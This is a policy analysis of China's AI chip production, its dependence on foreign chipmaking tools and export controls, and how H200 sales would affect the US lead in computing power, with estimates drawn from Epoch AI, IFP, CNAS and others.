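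With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million by then. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

Nvidia's advantage in total computing power falls from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. Its advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11 times over that period, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to about 9 times.

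The second ratio grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. A Rubin chip has twice the memory of a 144-gigabyte 950DT but more than 17 times the processing performance. Huawei could put less memory on each chip and make more chips, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC. The two ratios are still nearly equal in 2028, so weak chips would become the main limit only after that, and only if China's memory production keeps growing faster than its chips improve.

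Epoch AI's forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's new plan includes another such chip, the 960PR, whose modest bandwidth suggests it will not use HBM either. If Huawei made 2 million of them in 2028, they would add about 2 million H100-equivalents and bring Huawei's total to roughly 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

China could also put more of its memory capacity into HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, so the 100,000 for HBM would be a fifth of its capacity. If CXMT used half its capacity for HBM, and had the equipment to do so, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's. Better yields would raise that share.

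Huawei would have to smuggle in an enormous amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to come close to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers supply. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

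The gap looks smaller for 2030, but that forecast is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China's memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than Nvidia alone is making in 2026.

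## Which foreign machines and design software does China's chip industry still need?

China most needs foreign lithography machines. The most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, comes only from the Dutch company ASML, and the Dutch government has blocked its sale to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers instead push older ASML machines to their limits, producing chips about half as dense as Taiwan's best. Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground in most other steps of chipmaking. Much of the remaining dependence is on Dutch and Japanese companies, so Washington can exploit it only if their governments cooperate or give in to pressure.

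### From design to finished chip

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern with light, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection machines check for faults during this process. Finally, packaging firms cut the wafer into dies and join the logic dies to stacks of memory.

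In 2025 Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) attributes these figures to China's semiconductor industry association. The table combines the association's percentages with Epoch AI's list of suppliers and other sources discussed below.

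| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share of 2025 purchases | What Chinese firms offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US) | No reliable figure | Huawei has its own tools |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | 18% | Mostly machines for older chips and packaging |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Over 40% | Large suppliers, including Naura and AMEC |
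| Inspection and measurement | KLA and Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | 25% | A newer range from SiCarrier, a firm linked to Huawei |
| Memory stacking | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Disco (Japan) | No reliable figure | Some etching and polishing machines |
| Packaging | EV Group (Austria), Besi (Netherlands) | No reliable figure | Strong packaging companies; a first advanced bonding machine in 2026 |
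| Parts and servicing | ASML, Japanese component makers | No reliable figure | Independent engineers and grey-market parts |

The percentages cover factories for all kinds of chips, so the Chinese share in SMIC's most advanced lines is probably lower. Even a high average offers limited protection, because a production line can't make chips if it lacks one essential machine.

### Design software and the 2025 restriction

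American companies dominate chip-design software. In 2022 the US restricted sales to China of software for designing advanced chips, but Chinese firms could still buy tools for simpler ones. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the US extended the controls in 2025 to a much wider range of software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, then withdrew the new restrictions within two months in a trade deal over rare earths.

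A new chip usually takes more than a year to design, so the two-month restriction was too short to show whether Chinese companies could manage without the software. It showed more about whether Washington could keep up the pressure. The US lifted the restriction to get something that China controlled and American manufacturers needed just as badly.

The restriction also made little difference to Huawei, which already could not buy the software because it was on a US trade blacklist. Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities had built their own tools, and Huawei had used them to bring several phone processors to market. Researchers at Peking University recently announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking circuits. Ahmad and Wagner do not regard any of these tools as a full replacement for the American software.

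Ahmad and Wagner found one sign of the limits in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which appears to be designed with a single library of ready-made circuit blocks. For its comparable process, TSMC offers one library of compact blocks and another of faster ones, so designers can use the larger, faster blocks only where speed matters. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the use of a single library to SMIC's smaller customer base and the weaker Chinese design industry.

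### How old machines print small features

ASML's EUV machines print using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, which produces a coarser image. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

A single exposure in an immersion machine can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. That is too coarse for a modern chip, whose finest wires are less than half as far apart. (Names such as "7-nanometre" no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.) SMIC makes finer lines with a technique called multi-patterning. The factory prints parallel lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the original lines. The film remains, leaving two lines for every one printed. Repeating the process gives four.

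Doubling brings the spacing down to about 40 nanometres, and quadrupling could in principle bring it down to 20. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Kirin 9030 chip, which SMIC makes with N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC must have used quadrupling to make them. The next two layers of wire, at 38 and 40 nanometres, needed only doubling. To form the transistors' fins, SMIC apparently prints a pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres and quadruples it to reach a spacing of 32.

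This method depends heavily on deposition and etching, the steps in which Chinese toolmakers are strongest. But it produces only regular stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful circuits. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. That is about half the density of N3P (224 million), the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and slightly more than that of N6 (108 million), an older TSMC process that uses some EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, and the density figures support that, although people sometimes describe it as a 5-nanometre process.

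SMIC still has some room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match TSMC's 5-nanometre process. A further step, N+5, might reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each step requires quadrupling on more layers and leaves less margin for error. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage throughout.

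### The cost in yield and machine time

Making a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). A factory that uses immersion machines has to repeat the dozen or so most critical steps two to four times. The institute estimates that a Chinese factory spends one and a half to two times as much immersion-machine time on each wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV machines.

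The greater cost comes from chips that don't work. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that less than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with about 90 percent of TSMC's. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the American Enterprise Institute gives yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent higher than TSMC's. At a 20 percent yield, each working chip would cost SMIC six to seven times what it costs TSMC, if the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 90 percent. This is a rough estimate, because yields depend on chip size and neither source specifies which chips its figures cover.

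A commercial manufacturer would not accept these costs if it could buy EUV machines. SMIC accepts them because it has no alternative, its customers can't go to TSMC, and the state helps to pay.

A few immersion machines could pattern enough wafers for a million Ascend 950s in a year, so machine time limits production relatively little. The institute calculates that one machine running without a break could make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer each year. A million Ascend 950s would need about 40,000 wafers if 35 percent of the dies worked. Each wafer would go through 80 steps, 12 of which take four passes each, for a total of 116 passes per wafer and about 4.6 million overall. That would take two machines at the theoretical maximum speed, or four at half that speed.

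China has several hundred such machines. The institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. These machines also make phone processors and many other products, but China has easily enough of them for Huawei's AI chips. Lithography therefore limits how good China's AI chips are much more than how many it can make, which depends mainly on memory, as described above. A ban on new machines would thus do little to reduce Huawei's output in the next year or two.

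### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, began making immersion machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters story in The Standard. ASML ships about 130 a year. A source told Reuters that the Chinese machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

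SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes these deliveries as trials on production lines, not as additions to output. The machine reportedly prints features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning, but nobody has published its speed or accuracy. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns successive layers to within 2.5 nanometres. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from one of the teams that Aishengna absorbed to a 2008 ASML model.

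Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and Aishengna could plan only five machines for 2026 because of supply delays. Japanese restrictions on those parts could slow China's replacement for Dutch machines.

DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, said it bought more than 90 percent of its chipmaking systems' key components in China. SMEE also said these systems were moving into volume production. This seems to conflict with the earlier account, but both could be true if SMEE meant its simpler machines. As of August, the most advanced machine it was shipping was a 90-nanometre model without immersion.

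SMEE's record is also a reason for caution. It announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has used it. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMEE has only 4 percent of the world market even for i-line machines, an old type used to make basic chips. The paper calls lithography China's "most stubborn bottleneck" in chipmaking equipment.

### EUV prototypes

China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not made any chips. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) summarises the Reuters investigation that revealed it. Scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen completed the machine in early 2025, and it can generate EUV light. Tom's Hardware reported that it had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026. More than 3,000 researchers are reportedly working on the programme, with Huawei coordinating. The government wants working chips by 2028,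 but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

A production machine also needs a powerful EUV beam, because a weak one takes longer to expose each wafer. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600. ASML has since demonstrated 1,000 watts and told Bits&Chips that no obstacles remained to turning this into a product. A second Chinese team, led by a former ASML researcher, converts 3.4 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent.

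In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex unveiled another light source. The company says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and that it will have a commercial product in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the source's performance falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the US and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Another professor told Jo that state-funded projects have to show results to win more money.

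Epoch AI is less pessimistic than those experts, but it also expects no Chinese machine for making advanced chips until after 2030. The Ascend chips Huawei has scheduled up to 2029 will therefore almost certainly rely on multi-patterning.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies have done much better outside lithography. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker in 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was 27 billion yuan, four and a half times its revenue for all of 2020. SiCarrier presented about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025.

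Government policy guarantees these companies customers. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The $47.5 billion third round of the state's main chip investment fund is shifting money towards lithography and design software, where China is weakest.

In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the software company Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Aishengna, which combined engineers from SMEE and a Huawei-linked startup, looks like an early result.

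Inspection is a more serious weakness than the 25 percent share suggests, because multi-patterning creates more chances for error and a factory can only improve its yield if it can find where the errors occur. A shortage of good measuring machines would therefore make SMIC's lithography problem worse.

### Memory stacking and packaging

To stack memory for AI chips, a manufacturer etches deep holes through each die, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer thin and bonds the dies together. Epoch AI surveyed the tools for these steps and found that export controls cover them unevenly. The controls restrict machines for depositing the copper. They also restrict Lam Research's etching machines, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Grinding machines face limited restrictions, while dicing and bonding machines face none.

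An American company can't sell China a machine that a Japanese company can. The American company loses business, and China can still get the technology.

China is strong in packaging, and foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. But it still imports the best machines for hybrid bonding, the newest technique, which makes the direct copper connections that LogicFolding needs. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though this may reflect stockpiling as well as real demand. Naura introduced its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

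### Servicing the machines China already owns

ASML's immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML often sends its own engineers to do it. This gives foreign governments influence over machines already sold to China. Tom's Hardware notes that China now makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines, so a ban on servicing would affect current production, unlike a ban on sales.

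It is hard to predict how much damage such a ban would do. Chinese factories have been preparing for one by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. They could probably keep some machines running by taking parts from others, since making AI chips takes only a few machines. But poorly maintained machines would align layers less accurately, and multi-patterning tolerates very little misalignment. The most likely result is lower yields at first and machine failures later.

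### Controls in three countries

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed to restrict sales of certain lithography machines to China, but each country wrote its own rules. The Netherlands began to require licences for its more advanced immersion machines, then waited until September 2024 to add more immersion models and measuring tools. The American Enterprise Institute says the delay gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. In December 2024 the US added restrictions on software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning.

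The present rules depend largely on who is buying and what the buyer says the machine is for. In testimony to Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) said that the Dutch allow certain Chinese firms to buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980i, for making older chips, and that the firms then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced lines. Rules aimed at named companies also become less effective as technology spreads to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its two best processes to Hua Hong.

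Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) reported a congressional finding that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of sophisticated equipment in 2024. Inconsistent rules had let non-US companies sell to some Chinese firms that US companies could not supply.

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to remove these differences. It would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing machines they already have. If the Netherlands and Japan didn't adopt matching rules within 150 days, the US would impose controls unilaterally. It could do so under the foreign direct product rule, because ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a company in California. The American Enterprise Institute, which supports tighter controls, regards unilateral controls as a last resort.

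The Dutch government objects strongly. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise" and says his foreign minister, visiting Beijing in November, insisted that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The EU's trade commissioner also raised serious concerns. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the Dutch opposition, which is useful because Chinese state media have an interest in publicising a quarrel between allies.

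Lost sales are only part of the disagreement. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the act threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, but thought ASML could find other buyers for most of the machines. The larger dispute is over whether Washington may decide what a Dutch company sells. If Washington forces the ban through, the Dutch may be less willing to enforce it or to agree to the next one.

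In early December, ABC News reported that Congress could vote on the bill within days, while IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might be delayed until the new year. Until the rules change, ASML can keep servicing the machines that make Huawei's AI chips.

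## What would large H200 sales do to the US lead in computing power?

The US would keep most of its lead in computing power if it sold China a few hundred thousand H200s, but not if it sold several million. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 production of computing power at about 26 times Huawei's. If one million H200s had gone to China that year, the ratio would have fallen to about 12 to 1, and with three million to about 5 to 1. A 5-to-1 ratio converts to a lead of 12 to 21 months, depending on the assumed growth rate.

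### Many old chips in place of a few new ones

The 18-month claim is about the age of the best chip a Chinese customer can buy. Critics replied that quantity matters more than age, because developers train models on thousands of chips at once. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress's main study of the question, rates a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s at 36 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and a server with eight H200s at 16. A buyer who can't get 100,000 B300s can therefore match their arithmetic speed with 225,000 H200s. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips.

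Much AI work doesn't require joining the chips into one machine. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. A company can run many experiments at once on separate groups of chips, and it can serve users the same way.

The older H200 chips cost more than B300s for the same result. IFP divides the cost of a typical training cluster into servers, the network between them, and energy. Matching a B300 cluster takes 2.25 times as many H200 servers. Each H200 server rents for 55 percent of the price of a B300 server and draws 68 percent of the power, while network costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. The table applies those figures to a B300 cluster that costs 100 units.

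| Part of the cost | B300 cluster | Multiplier for H200s | Equivalent H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 1.23 | 87 |
| Network | 19 | 2.25 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 1.52 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 145 |

IFP's own figure, which allows for extra layers of network switches, is about 50 percent more. That is a large expense, but China's government already subsidises the country's chip industry and could cover part of it.

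The premium is much larger with 4-bit numbers, which triple the B300's speed but don't speed up the H200. An H200 cluster would then cost about five times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that used this extra speed to train large models. If developers learn to do so, the H200 will become a poor and expensive substitute for the B300 in training.

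Electricity supply is a smaller obstacle in China than it would be in most countries. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the US in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Three million H200s would draw up to 3.8 gigawatts, based on IFP's figure for each server. That is about four times the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts at about 0.95 gigawatts.

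Finding space for the chips could take longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Unless Chinese companies already had suitable empty buildings, they could not have been running three million H200s within a year of Trump's decision.

Chinese companies already use more power for the same amount of computing because their chips are weaker. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of a rack of 72 Blackwells but draws 559 kilowatts, compared with the rack's 145, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the three working buildings at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, draw 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about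 0.6 at Colossus 2. An H200 in an eight-chip server needs at most 1.3 kilowatts, so it would save a Chinese buyer power.

Networking makes H200s a worse substitute for Blackwells on some tasks than on others. Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 Blackwells but only eight H200s, and large models with many experts run much better when more chips share those links. This is partly why Nvidia can advertise a thirtyfold advantage for Blackwell. IFP divides that figure by 2 because Nvidia assumed 4-bit arithmetic that few developers could use, by 3.5 for the difference in networking, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. These adjustments reduce Blackwell's advantage to about 1.7 times per dollar.

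The networking correction is the doubtful step because it assumes that a buyer could link H200s in groups far larger than eight. Nvidia once advertised such groups but no longer seems to sell them. Industry experts told IFP that without them, running a large model of this kind at normal commercial speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. Most training does not need such large groups, so H200s are a better substitute for training than for answering users quickly. In July 2026, Chinese officials wanted to reserve H200s for training.

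### From 900,000 chips to three million

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He did not base these numbers on orders or licences. He noted that China had provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and that three million H200s would be only about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. Those three million chips would still give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

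Epoch AI's later production estimates broadly support that date. Under those estimates, Huawei would reach three million H100-equivalents in 2028 only if it made about two million chips with slower memory, on top of those it could make with Chinese HBM.

McGuire also considered a case in which Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the three million H200s equally, giving each company 750,000. A company that put all its chips in one place would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's first Colossus, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

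That comparison went out of date within months. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, calculated that 280,000 H200s would match Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026. By November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, twice the computing power of McGuire's hypothetical Chinese site.

But a site half as large as the record is only about seven months behind, because Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. With McGuire's exports for 2027, each Chinese company would have 1.9 million H200s by the end of that year. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, again about twice as many. The largest Chinese sites would stay close to the largest American ones if each company put all its chips in one place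 and supplied that site with up to 2.4 gigawatts of power.

Other analysts started from the legal limit on sales to China, which is half of Nvidia's US sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, so China could buy 850,000. AMD's MI325X raised the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS assumed that the US would approve only those two chips, because they were the only eligible ones subject to the 25 percent tariff. If the US approved every eligible model, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

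These studies express the effect of H200 sales as a multiple of what China could make itself, but they disagree about how much it could make. The table compares their assumptions with the 1.1 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's more recent figures. McGuire's production figure is converted from his most generous case, and those for IAPS and the Institute for Progress are calculated backwards from their results.

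| Estimate | H200-equivalents exported | Assumed Chinese output in 2026 | Exports as a multiple of that output | Multiple using 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 3 million | About 1.3 million | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Institute for Progress, January 2026 | Up to 1 million | About 250,000 | 4 | 0.9 |
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| IAPS | 890,000 | Under 360,000 | More than 2.5 | 0.8 |

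CNAS had averaged two forecasts of Chinese production. The lower one assumed Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, and neither counted the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's chips in 2026. With the higher production estimate, exports at the legal limit would have nearly doubled China's supply of new computing power for the year, while the Institute for Progress had expected exports to multiply it by about five. McGuire's result barely changes, because he had deliberately assumed high Chinese production.

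IFP's December study compared the two countries directly and reached the most alarming result. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The higher figures assume that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, and the range also reflects uncertainty about Chinese demand. IFP allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, some smuggled Blackwells, and Nvidia making fewer Blackwells to make more H200s.

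The upper end of that range is plausible. Based on Epoch AI's production figures, about 2.2 million H200s would lower the ratio to 6.7. Lowering it to 1.2 would take roughly ten million, which would cost $250 billion even at $25,000 each. IFP may have expected Nvidia to produce less in 2026 than it did, but H200s alone seem unlikely to bring China close to parity with the US.

### Turning a ratio into months

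To compare these scenarios with the 18-month claim, one has to convert a ratio of computing power into time. If the leader's computing power multiplies by a constant factor each year, the conversion is:

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates are 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. A simple illustration uses these as the American and Chinese totals and counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, since the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. Exporting one million H200s to China would then reduce the American total to 22 million and raise the Chinese total to 1.88 million, a ratio of 11.7 to 1.

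The length of the US lead depends as much on how fast computing power grows as on exports. McGuire cites growth by a factor of 4.2 a year in the computing power used to train leading models. At that rate, an 18-month lead means having 8.6 times as much computing power (4.2 to the power of 1.5). Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for leading language models is a factor of 5 a year. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

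| H200s exported in 2026 | Ratio | Lead at 2.5× a year | Lead at 4.2× a year | Lead at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 43 months | 27 months | 24 months |
| 600,000 | 15 | 36 months | 23 months | 20 months |
| 1 million | 12 | 32 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 3 million | 5 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Exports that leave an 18-month lead | | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |

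The slowest rate best matches the ratio because both describe chip production. At that rate, the US could have exported nearly four million H200s in 2026 and still been 18 months ahead.

The faster rates instead give an estimate of how long ago American developers trained models with as much computing power as Chinese developers could use now. That estimate works only if each country's largest training runs are in proportion to its chip supply. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so a Chinese company could partly make up for a small national supply by devoting a larger share of it to one model.

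Growth in training compute may also slow. According to Epoch AI, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Leading developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and it would take 2.2 million H200s to cut the lead to 18 months.

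Exporting three million H200s would change the ratio almost entirely by raising China's computing power. The chips equal 13 percent of Nvidia's output, but adding them to Huawei's total would more than quadruple it. If making them also delayed some Blackwell chips, the further effect on the ratio would be small. It would be 4.6 instead of 5.2 if each exported H200 displaced 1.7 times its own performance in B200s, as the Institute for Progress estimates.

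The example leaves out other chipmakers, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that either country already owned. It also counts all of Nvidia's output as American, though many of its customers are outside the US. Including Google and the smaller Chinese designers raises the ratios slightly, to about 28 to 1 without exports and 7 to 1 with three million H200s.

Existing stocks make a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of only 7 to 1. According to CNAS, American computing power has historically tripled every year. At that rate, a 7 to 1 ratio is a lead of about 22 months.

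Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. Chinese production in 2026 would bring the stock to about three million, and another three million H200s would double it. That would cut the US lead, measured by stock, by nearly eight months to about 14, below the claimed 18, even though the US would still be 21 months ahead in production.

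### Quotas and newer chips

Officials told Albergotti that they did not expect to sell enough H200s to matter, and that they could control the number through licensing. Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought this was realistic. The Commerce Department can specify how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. Three other departments also have a say.

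He also cited as a precedent the chip partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that Trump announced in May 2025. They were to involve millions of processors, but the first approvals took six months and covered 35,000.

Small H200 sales might add less to China's computing power than the total capacity of the chips sold. Phillips-Robins expected that if China bought only a few hundred thousand, many would replace chips that its companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. This doesn't apply to sales in the millions, which would far exceed the smuggled supply. IFP argues that legal imports would not replace Huawei's chips, because Chinese demand is large enough to absorb both.

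Sales volumes in 2026 were low, as predicted, though largely because China restricted imports. Nvidia's reported sales would amount to 60,000 to 96,000 chips, which reduces the ratio in the example only from 26 to about 24. Releasing the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would reduce it to 15.

The power to limit sales helps only if officials use it before the chips are delivered. CNAS describes the January rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any time. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and that a buyer who has received several hundred thousand chips has little to fear from losing the right to buy more. IAPS also expected the legal limit to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, as American companies bought more H200s.

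A fixed quota would matter less each year because total chip output keeps growing. Suppose the US had let China buy one million H200s in both 2026 and 2027. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times and Huawei's doubled, the US lead would recover from 12 to 1 in the first year to about 20 to 1 in the second. CNAS accepts this argument but warns that chipmakers will use the H200 decision to press for exports of better chips. A million B300s would match the computing power of 2.25 million H200s when using 8-bit numbers, and of nearly seven million when using 4-bit numbers.

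Officials also stressed that American companies would keep the newest chips. These chips lower their costs and make large models respond faster, and both advantages should grow as Rubin replaces Blackwell. But a competitor can still train a model of the same size by using more of the older chips. IFP estimates that this adds 50 percent to costs, which is a fair measure of how much the B300 protected American developers in training.

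### Chinese data centres abroad

Executives at leading American AI companies told Albergotti they worried less about the chips' use inside China than that Chinese companies such as Alibaba might use H200s to build data centres around the world and undercut American prices. Gregory Allen said the Chinese were "willing to lose hundreds of billions of dollars just to gain market share." The usual precedent is solar panels. American companies pioneered them, but subsidised Chinese manufacturers now dominate the market.

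This would be a new kind of competition. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to rise to nine times by 2027.

McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy enough chips. If he is right, exports would narrow the gap in both spending and computing power. He envisages an AI version of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, with subsidised data centres for developing countries.

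A shortage of chips is probably only part of the explanation, though. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Three million H200s would cost $75 billion to $120 billion at $25,000 to $40,000 each, not including buildings and power. With so little AI revenue, the Chinese companies would need money from their other businesses or from the state to buy that many. The $15 billion in subsidies that IFP allowed for would pay for 600,000 chips at most.

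The January rule does not ease exports to Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so these companies are more likely to use H200s at home and send their Ascends abroad, or to serve foreign customers over the internet from data centres in China. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with only 100,000 H200s, though heavier use by each person would sharply reduce the number of users.

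Ascends would be harder to sell abroad than at home. The Inner Mongolia site uses more than three times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, which is tolerable where electricity is plentiful but a serious handicap where it is scarce. White House officials told Albergotti that Chinese firms had no services comparable to those of the large American cloud companies and posed no serious threat to them abroad.

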